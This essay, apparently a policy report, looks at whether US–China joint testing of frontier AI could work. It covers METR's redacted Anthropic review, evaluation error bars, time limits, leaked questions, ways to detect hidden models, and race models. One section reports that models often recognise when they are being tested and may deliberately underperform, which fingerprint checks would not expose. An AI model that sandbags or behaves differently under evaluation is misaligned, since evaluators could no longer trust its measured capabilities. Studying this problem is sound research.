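METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed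 that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company let METR publish the estimate itself. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a concern about proliferation.

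METR had negotiated permission to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR found some redactions hard to describe without giving away what they covered. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the redactions affected one of the report's most important findings, that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration.

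A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied for the committee the same day, under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy of the report by 11 December.

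The United States and Russia applied Byrne's distinction for years by giving each other nuclear data that they kept from the public. It is less helpful here because Anthropic mainly wants to hide its methods from competing developers, some of them Chinese. An American company that won't show the evidence to a committee in an allied parliament is very unlikely to show it to the Chinese government.

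An earlier Anthropic report shows that a coarse answer can hide how close a figure is to a cutoff. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

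With a margin of error that large, "not crossed" was misleadingly definite. The memorandum could allow three answers for each threshold: clearly below, close, and clearly above. A government would reveal slightly more by admitting it was close, but its rival would have some warning before the answer changed to "clearly above".

It may be safest to leave out the field for the pace of progress and let each side calculate the rate from test scores. If a country's best model scored 1,260 in one memorandum and its new best model, finished six months later, scored 1,700, the country would have gained about 73 points a month. METR made a similar calculation from benchmark scores and found that Anthropic's had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The difference may have arisen because Anthropic's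 earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Reporting scores in 200-point bands would make this calculation useless over six months, since the gain could be anything from 200 to 600 points. Over two years, the same uncertainty of 200 points either way would average only about eight points a month. A rival would eventually learn how fast the other country was improving, but not how much of the work AI was doing.

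## How could a joint result mislead, by accident or by design?

Suppose the United States and China protect their secrets well enough to run a joint test. The American model solves 61 of 100 hacking tasks and the Chinese model solves 55. American officials would probably announce a six-point lead, but the result would not show that either model was better.

### How much of a gap is chance?

The hundred tasks are a sample of the many that the testers could have chosen, and a different hundred would have given different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. If a model solves a share s of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

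SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

The standard error for a score of 61 tasks out of 100 is 4.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or ±10 points, for both the American and Chinese scores. The margin on the difference between them is about ±14 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from an American lead of 20 points to a Chinese lead of eight. Two equally good models would differ by six points or more about 40% of the time.

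Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and only a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet both standards, the number of tasks they must give each model is

n = 7.85 × (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) / d²

where d is the difference between the scores s₁ and s₂. For scores of 61% and 55%, n is about 1,060. Smaller gaps need many more tasks. According to Digital Today, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 71.4% on its hardest security puzzles, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. With one attempt at each task, it would take about 4,200 tasks to confirm that difference.

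Testers need fewer tasks if they give both models the same ones and compare the results task by task. Suppose both models solve 46 of the 100 tasks, the American model alone solves another 15, and the Chinese model alone solves another nine. The margin of error on the six-point difference falls to about ±10 points, and around 520 tasks would be enough to detect it. But a task-by-task comparison exposes each model's weak spots. A sealed computer could avoid this by printing only the overall difference.

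Repeating each task also helps detect smaller differences. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 tasks, making ten attempts at each instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But long hacking tests allow only a few attempts. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that a model has not crossed a danger threshold.

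A joint test would probably present each task in both English and Chinese, and testers might count the two versions separately. A model that solves one version will usually solve the other, so the second adds little information. Miller examined a mathematics test with 250 problems in ten languages and found that treating all 2,500 versions as independent made the standard error look about half its true size. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. With errors of that size, a margin reported as ±3 points should be between ±5 and ±7.5.

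Comparing many scores can also mislead. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that, after a correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. A joint report would need a similar correction. Without one, two equally good models that took 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of showing a "significant" difference on at least one, and either government could quote the test that suited it.

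Even a precise score may not apply beyond the tasks in the test. NIST's *New Report* introduces a guide to evaluation statistics by CAISI, the American safety institute. The guide distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions. Rival governments would mostly care about accuracy on all similar questions.

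The governments would also struggle to choose a balanced set of tasks, because people are poor judges of which tasks are hard for models. When CAISI analysed the results of 22 models on a set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The same may be true of hacking challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 30% of the "medium" challenges and 39% of the "hard" ones. American and Chinese experts could agree on every label and still produce an unbalanced test, so they would do better to try the tasks on public models first.

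### Time limits, settings and leaked questions

Adding tasks reduces random error but not errors caused by how testers run the test. In November 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest hacking test, which simulates a company network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all 12 runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished.

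The two models had equal success rates, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra would have failed in more than half. A spending limit of $300 per run would have had a similar effect, since the median costs were $168 and $429 respectively. Two governments' choice of limit could therefore make equal success rates look far apart, or hide a real difference between models.

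One solution is to report results for a range of limits. For an easier simulated network, AISI plotted the average number of steps each model completed against the amount of text it had used, up to 100 million tokens. Readers can pick the limit they consider realistic. However, longer runs are expensive, and for three of the models AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that.

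Settings that look harmless can also change a score. Miller describes a hypothetical true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly ranges from 33% to 100%, depending on the question, and averages 67%. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, raises its score to 75% without changing its knowledge.

A developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model, so a foreign team is likely to get a lower score. A test result obtained under fair conditions is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

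Leaked questions can make even that minimum too high. If a model has learned the answers to a share L of the questions, and can solve a share s of the rest, its score will be

L + (1 − L)s.

A model that could solve half the tasks on its own would score 60% if it had also learned the answers to a random fifth of all the tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes an American testing programme, launched in July 2026, that keeps its questions from developers for this reason. China would be unlikely to rely on the programme, because it could not check that the US government had kept the questions from American companies.

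In a joint test, each country could write half the tasks, and the testers could report the scores on each half separately. If the American model did much better on the American half while the Chinese model did equally well on both, the American tasks might have leaked to the American model's developer, or they might suit American models better.

The two governments would have few established standards to use. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

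### How quickly results go out of date

AI models change much faster than the missiles covered by START. The treaty's six-monthly updates worked because a missile's performance changed little between them, and because each side reported changes in its numbers within five days.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not break into the network in any attempt. Suppose the United States had declared GPT-5.6 Sol as its best model in July 2026, with the next update due in January 2027. Before that update, OpenAI would have released two models that broke in on every completed run. The declaration would have been accurate when China received it but badly misleading by the autumn.

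The result has limits because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models extra access at the start. But Irregular also found a large improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on its easy challenges and from 27% to 59% on a separate set of complete attacks. Neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges.

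AISI has tried to measure how fast AI models are improving at hacking by tracking the length of the tasks, in human expert time, that they can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Over a six-month reporting cycle, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one.

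The capability gap can also change. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking, a larger gap than it found in 2026. AISI warned that its 2026 estimate did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Tests also go out of date. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If the best models always pass a test, it can't show which of them is better unless it also compares their time or cost. If American and Chinese officials spent a year negotiating a set of tasks, their models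 might by the end solve nearly all of them at the first attempt.

Notifications like START's could be a partial remedy. A government would have to report within days that a new model had passed an agreed score in its developer's own tests, and a joint test would follow. The joint test need not take long, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, before its public launch. But the governments would have to define a new model by its abilities rather than its name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes two versions of a model that were both called Mythos Preview. The earlier version completed an attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts, and the later one in six. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time, but the later version also solved an industrial simulation that no previous model had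 solved, so it probably was better.

### Models that recognise a test

A government could fake a low score more easily than a high one. It might do so to make its rival complacent, or to hide an ability it hoped to use. It could submit a weaker model and hide a stronger one, or submit its best model and make it underperform. A proof that a named model produced the score would not expose either trick.

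Underperformance is a worry because models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. It measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's).

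This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they think about being tested unprompted or behave differently as a result. Some evidence suggests that they do think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's written remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. But testers cannot rely on such remarks, because models that do not write out their reasoning make them less than 1% of the time and may still have noticed the test.

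A model in a joint test would have plenty of clues that it was being tested, such as a missing internet connection and a long list of artificial tasks. If it deliberately underperformed, checking its fingerprint would not reveal this, because the fingerprint would still match the deployed version. The testers could compare its score with records of its performance in everyday use, but a government might refuse to share them, especially if the users were soldiers or spies. The testers would also have trouble telling a deliberate failure from one caused by a poor prompt or a software bug.

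Measurements of test recognition are not yet good enough to settle such disputes. Li and colleagues found that their results depended partly on which models had produced the records of ordinary use, and that this could change the ranking. A government that claimed that its rival's model recognised tests would be relying on a new and disputable method.

### Could a country hide its best model?

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was assessing an unreleased model, Astra, and could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that includes devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. A government that wanted to hide such a model would have said nothing about it.

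A finished model is only a set of files, but training one takes many chips, a lot of electricity and usually hundreds of people, so proposals for finding hidden models focus on these resources. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must check both that a country has described its declared uses of AI chips truthfully and that it has no undeclared ones, either inside known data centres or at hidden sites. A cheating government would exploit whichever check was weakest. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a secret project in a known data centre but a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the government would build a hidden site.

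Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover much of the same ground. These are the main methods in the two reports:

| Method | How it could reveal a hidden model | What the country has to accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Confidential analysis of all its AI work, and perhaps new chips | Attackers may break the security |
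| Network taps | Data passing between chips does not fit the declared work | Monitoring devices inside its data centres | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips use more power than the declared work requires | Sensors, and repeats of some of its work on a jointly guarded computer | Small projects fall within the margin of error |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips are missing from declared sites | Inspections and cameras | Many chips are already in use |
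| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the project | Regular meetings between its staff and inspectors | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Employees contradict each other | Foreign questioning of its engineers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking uncover the project | Nothing, since the rival acts alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

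Suppose a country has 100,000 chips in its declared data centres, and inspectors using off-chip sensors can account for 95% of their use. The remaining 5% equals 5,000 chips running continuously. That is probably too few to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time, but it could be enough to train an existing model further in hacking. Baker and colleagues accept that off-chip sensors work best when a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter much.

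Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start now by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, they might check a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from several computers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the computer that sent the signal. This method would give only a rough location, and an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the result.

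Whistleblowers could expose a secret project without any new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With a team of 20, the chance would fall to 18%. The real odds could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. AI may also reduce the number of people needed to build a model, which would make secrets easier to keep.

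### What the checks would cost

The best methods for finding a hidden model are very intrusive. In the system that Baker and colleagues describe, countries would declare their models' weights, training data and code. Technology would keep them confidential, but the monitoring equipment would still have to handle the secrets that joint assessment is supposed to protect. Each side would suspect that the equipment was being used for spying or sabotage. Both sides might also have to replace insecure chips. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

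Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. That may eventually prove right, but chip security's record is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 flaws found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they examined need years of research.

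The two governments could limit a joint assessment to establishing that a country has a model at least as good as a certain score, and leave the rival's intelligence agencies to look for a better one. Baker and colleagues note that it is easier to verify a narrow claim about what a country has done than to verify that it has done nothing else. The narrower assessment would require no foreign equipment in data centres beyond what the test itself needed. It would give the rival reliable evidence of a minimum capability, but not the reliable maximum needed to rule out a large hidden lead.

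If a check produced a suspicious result, the other side would not have to treat it as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating the site, and demanding more intrusive checks only if doubts remain. The 1990 dispute over Soviet tanks shows why this order makes sense, since much of the missing equipment had an innocent or at least legal explanation.

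Several kinds of cheating would probably escape even a thorough system:

- A government could train a model before the checks began and leave it out of the first declaration.
- It could steal a rival's weights and avoid most of the training altogether.
- It could run a few copies of a secret model on a small number of chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods mainly for activities that use thousands of chips for several months.
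- It could declare a model honestly but keep secret the tools and prompts that make it much better at hacking.

Deliberate underperformance by a declared model would be even harder to detect. Chip counts, power readings and cryptographic proofs could all be correct even if the score was far below what the model could do.

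## Would accurate knowledge of the gap calm a race or intensify it?

Suppose a joint test avoids these problems and gives the American and Chinese governments an accurate figure for the capability gap. The argument for joint assessment depends on both then behaving more cautiously. This seems likely for a government that had been overrating its rival, as the United States did during the missile gap. But a government that finds its rival close behind may cut corners to stay ahead, and in some formal models of technology races, more information makes a disaster more likely.

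### A race in which caution costs speed

Much of this work builds on a model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

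Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The researchers compare three conditions:

- No information: no team knows any capability, even its own.
- Private information: each team knows only its own capability.
- Public information: every team knows every capability.

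Suppose there are two teams, capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can just overtake it by choosing a safety level of *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The team behind will not try to overtake as long as letting the leader win is worth at least as much, so the most safety the leader can afford is

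s = Δ / e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. At maximum enmity, a narrow lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% risk of disaster, while a wide lead of 0.8 reduces the risk to 20%. At an enmity of 0.5, the risks are 80% and zero.

### Why knowing more can be worse

A team that knows only its own capability cannot react to the gap. With two teams, its best safety level is *c* / (1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams are more careful. Here are two races at maximum enmity:

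| Race | Leader's capability | Other team's capability | Risk if capabilities are private | Risk if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1.8 | 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| Lopsided | 1.0 | 0.2 | 50% | 20% |

In the close race, the leader knows it is strong and takes care until it learns that its rival is almost as strong. In the lopsided race, the leader is fairly weak and cuts corners because it fears that its rival may be stronger. Once it learns how weak the rival is, it can slow down.

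Whether disclosure is dangerous on average depends on which kind of race is more common. With private information, the risk is high only when both teams are weak. With public information, it is high whenever they are close. When µ is large, and capability therefore matters much more than cutting corners, two teams are more likely to be close than to be both weak. The model gives these average risks for two teams:

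| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |

In the model, a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, including their own, but governments can hardly be ignorant of what their own countries' AI models can do. A joint assessment would move them from knowing only their own side's capabilities towards knowing each other's. They have already gone part of the way, since American testers can download most leading Chinese models.

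### When a small lead does not decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins, which makes even a tiny lead decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the first wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50.

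In a race that depends mostly on luck, cutting corners gains little, so even close rivals stay careful after they learn how close they are. States that are far apart still benefit from learning the size of the gap. In one simulation with high enmity, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they were racing in secret.

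It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. In 2023 the three researchers warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has since been fast, as AISI's hacking tests show. Governments may see the race as decisive if they conclude that more money and chips reliably produce better models. But a lead of a few months has not yet put either country out of the race, and nobody knows whether the race has an end point.

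The three researchers also considered what happens if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, as they probably could in AI. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both take fewer precautions.

A wide gap may not be safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is not very capable or hostility is moderate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Stafford and others found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

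### Watching whether a rival slows down

In the two models with safety levels, each side chooses its precautions once. Real governments can watch each other and respond, so information can also let each side slow down without fearing that the other will secretly carry on.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Once the danger is high enough, each would like to stop if the other does too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a delay, a firm that stops first may fall far behind before its rival notices, so both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

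Faster news can also do harm. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. This matters most when each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational rather than the kind that never stops. In that case, a small improvement in transparency can prevent both from stopping early, while a larger one makes early stopping possible again.

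In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can also slow down without stopping. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of a firm's top speed, and the firms would be safe if they kept to that pace. But each new model stays hidden inside the firm for a time L before release, so a firm that secretly races can build a lead of

L(1 − g)

before its rival finds out. If models stay hidden for six months and safety research moves at half of top speed, the secret lead is worth three months of development at full speed.

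Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, firms race no matter how open they are with each other. When it is high, they can keep to the safe pace even if they learn of each other's progress after long delays. In between, restraint lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit. They therefore suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR track progress inside the firms, and add that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

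This is a strong argument for joint assessment only if the two governments are prepared to slow down. If they learn the gap and keep racing, they get none of this benefit and may behave like the leader in the close race. If data is exchanged every six months, L could also be six months or more, which may be too long.

Two other models concern when rivals would choose restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. It calculates how harmful an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for each choice to serve a state's own interests, with the capability gap as one of the variables. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a bargain in which the state behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the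 gap is within a certain range. Governments would need to measure the gap fairly well to know whether it was within that range.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Information about a state's capabilities can also help a rival win a war, but all these models consider only its effect on the race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money and inspectors could catch cheating, because inspectors also see things that would help an attacker.

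Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects a violation. A deal needs τ to be high enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum, τ₁. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal. This sets a maximum, τ₂. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

τ₁ ≤ τ₂.

If a state's own satellites and spies already reach τ₁, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. The trade-off is hardest when a weapon is small, quick to build or similar to a civilian product, or when other secrets are kept at the same sites.

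After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. Limiting armies and air forces would have required inspections, and the powers failed to do it. British ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how low their military supplies had fallen, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

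Refusing inspection can also mislead a rival. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but feared that inspectors would help the Americans overthrow Saddam. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that turned down a joint AI test to protect its secrets could likewise lead its rival to assume the worst.

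Negotiators have sometimes found ways to limit what inspections reveal. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections. The Americans had devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that worked much like an information barrier, showing whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

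A joint assessment that sets no limits on AI does not have to detect violations, so it can work with less access than an arms-control treaty. But it can still reveal too much. A score showing that a country's models are poor at cyber defence would expose that weakness even if inspectors never saw the weights. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could report only whether a state is complying, but each side would have to trust that party to report honestly and keep out spies.

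### When it pays to show a capability

Some states want their rivals to know how strong they are. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Revealing one may impress a rival, but it also helps the rival defend against it. They argue that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the rival can respond effectively. Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War.

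For AI, this suggests that governments would show general abilities more readily than particular methods. A country could demonstrate that its model can break into well-defended networks, because its rival could not quickly secure every network. It would be less willing to show a specific software flaw that the rival could fix the next day. Holmes (2020) makes a similar distinction in *Article Review 145*, a review of their article, noting that a navy can show that it can hit ships from hundreds of miles away while keeping the missile's technical details secret.

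Holmes also points out that American warships looked weaker than Soviet ones even though they were better. Soviet ships carried their missiles and guns in view on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. An agreed test would reduce this kind of error, which is one reason a country that benefits from looking strong might refuse it.

States may also use disclosure against each other. *Selective Disclosure*, a report by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, treats decisions about what to reveal, and when, as part of great-power competition. A government could submit a model that excels at one task to frighten its rival into spending on defences. If both governments choose what to show, their results can be accurate and still give a distorted picture.

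### What past races suggest

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases:

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race to build ICBMs: high risk |
| Capabilities known | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race is the clearest example of knowledge intensifying competition. The Americans had underrated the Soviet satellite programme, and Eisenhower made speed a priority only after Sputnik. The first American satellite followed within four months. But Sputnik was a surprise, and it showed that the Soviets had powerful rockets without showing how few missiles they had. This helped create the mistaken belief in a missile gap. A high score on one AI test could have a similar effect if a government treated it as evidence of a rival's overall military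 strength.

The other cases are weaker evidence. It is not obvious which rival South Africa was close to in capability. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have good reasons not to, including the threat of retaliation, so knowing how far behind they are may have little effect on their decision. The researchers also chose the cases to illustrate a model, so it is unsurprising that the cases fit it well.

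Accurate information may also fail to stop a race that has begun. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But according to Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

Data exchanges are harder to learn from, because rivals tend to start them when relations are already improving. The START memorandum, the CFE declarations and the joint nuclear tests all date from the end of the Cold War. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can work out how to verify it.

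Comparing rivals that exchange data with those that don't can be misleading if improving relations make both exchanges and spending cuts more likely. Suppose there are 100 rivalries, and relations are improving in half of them. Military spending falls in 80% of the improving rivalries and 20% of the others, whether or not they exchange data. If 70% of the improving rivals and 10% of the others exchange data, spending falls in 29 of the 40 rivalries with an exchange (about 73%) but only 21 of the 60 without one (35%). Exchanges would appear to double the chance of lower spending even though they had no effect.

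Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that states also seek agreements to gain an advantage, so their willingness to negotiate doesn't prove that relations are good. Data exchanges can also survive bad relations for a while. Exchanges under New START continued for almost nine years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, although relations did not recover.

If states agree to monitoring only where it is fairly safe, as Coe and Vaynman argue, the historical record is also biased toward the least dangerous exchanges. It may therefore be a poor guide to AI, where the secrets are more valuable and harder to separate from what testers need to see.

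The best evidence comes from information that improved for reasons unrelated to diplomacy. When satellites corrected the American count of Soviet missiles in 1961, relations were poor, and the United States carried on with its missile programmes. The two countries failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the later SALT I talks, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Relations had also warmed by then, which may explain part of the difference. The episode suggests that accurate information can help rivals agree on limits later, even if it does not calm them at first.

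### When disclosure should help or harm

The effect of a joint assessment should depend on both the true gap and what each side believed before:

| True gap | Mistaken belief | Likely effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | The leader overrated its rival | Calming, because the leader can afford more caution |
| Wide | The state behind underrated the leader | Uncertain: it may give up the race or take desperate risks |
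| Narrow | The leader underrated its rival | Intensifying, as after Sputnik |
| Narrow | The state behind overrated the leader | Intensifying, because it learns that it could still win |

Whether a gap is wide or narrow depends on how much time cutting corners would save. Suppose taking every precaution would delay a new model by four months. At maximum enmity, the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 50% risk of disaster for a lead of two months and none for a lead of four months or more. The disagreement over whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind could therefore matter a great deal.

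A narrow gap would be less dangerous if the two sides were less hostile to each other. It would also be less dangerous if they agreed before the test how both would slow down if they turned out to be close, with checks frequent enough to catch either side secretly speeding up. That agreement would be easier to negotiate then, while neither side knows whether the result will favour it.

A wide gap is safest if the state behind does not expect the leader to abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a rivalry in which only the leader knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival cannot learn the leader's intentions from a capability test. If it fears they are hostile, an accurate report of a large and growing lead could tempt it to attack or sabotage the leader while it still can.

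China seems more likely than the United States to get an unwelcome surprise from a joint assessment, since it knows less about its rival's models. Chinese officials might learn that they are further behind than they thought. For American officials, the most likely surprise would be an unreleased Chinese model that nearly matches their own. That discovery could start the kind of sprint that the assessment is supposed to prevent.

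## What have the United States and China agreed, and what do supporters and critics say?

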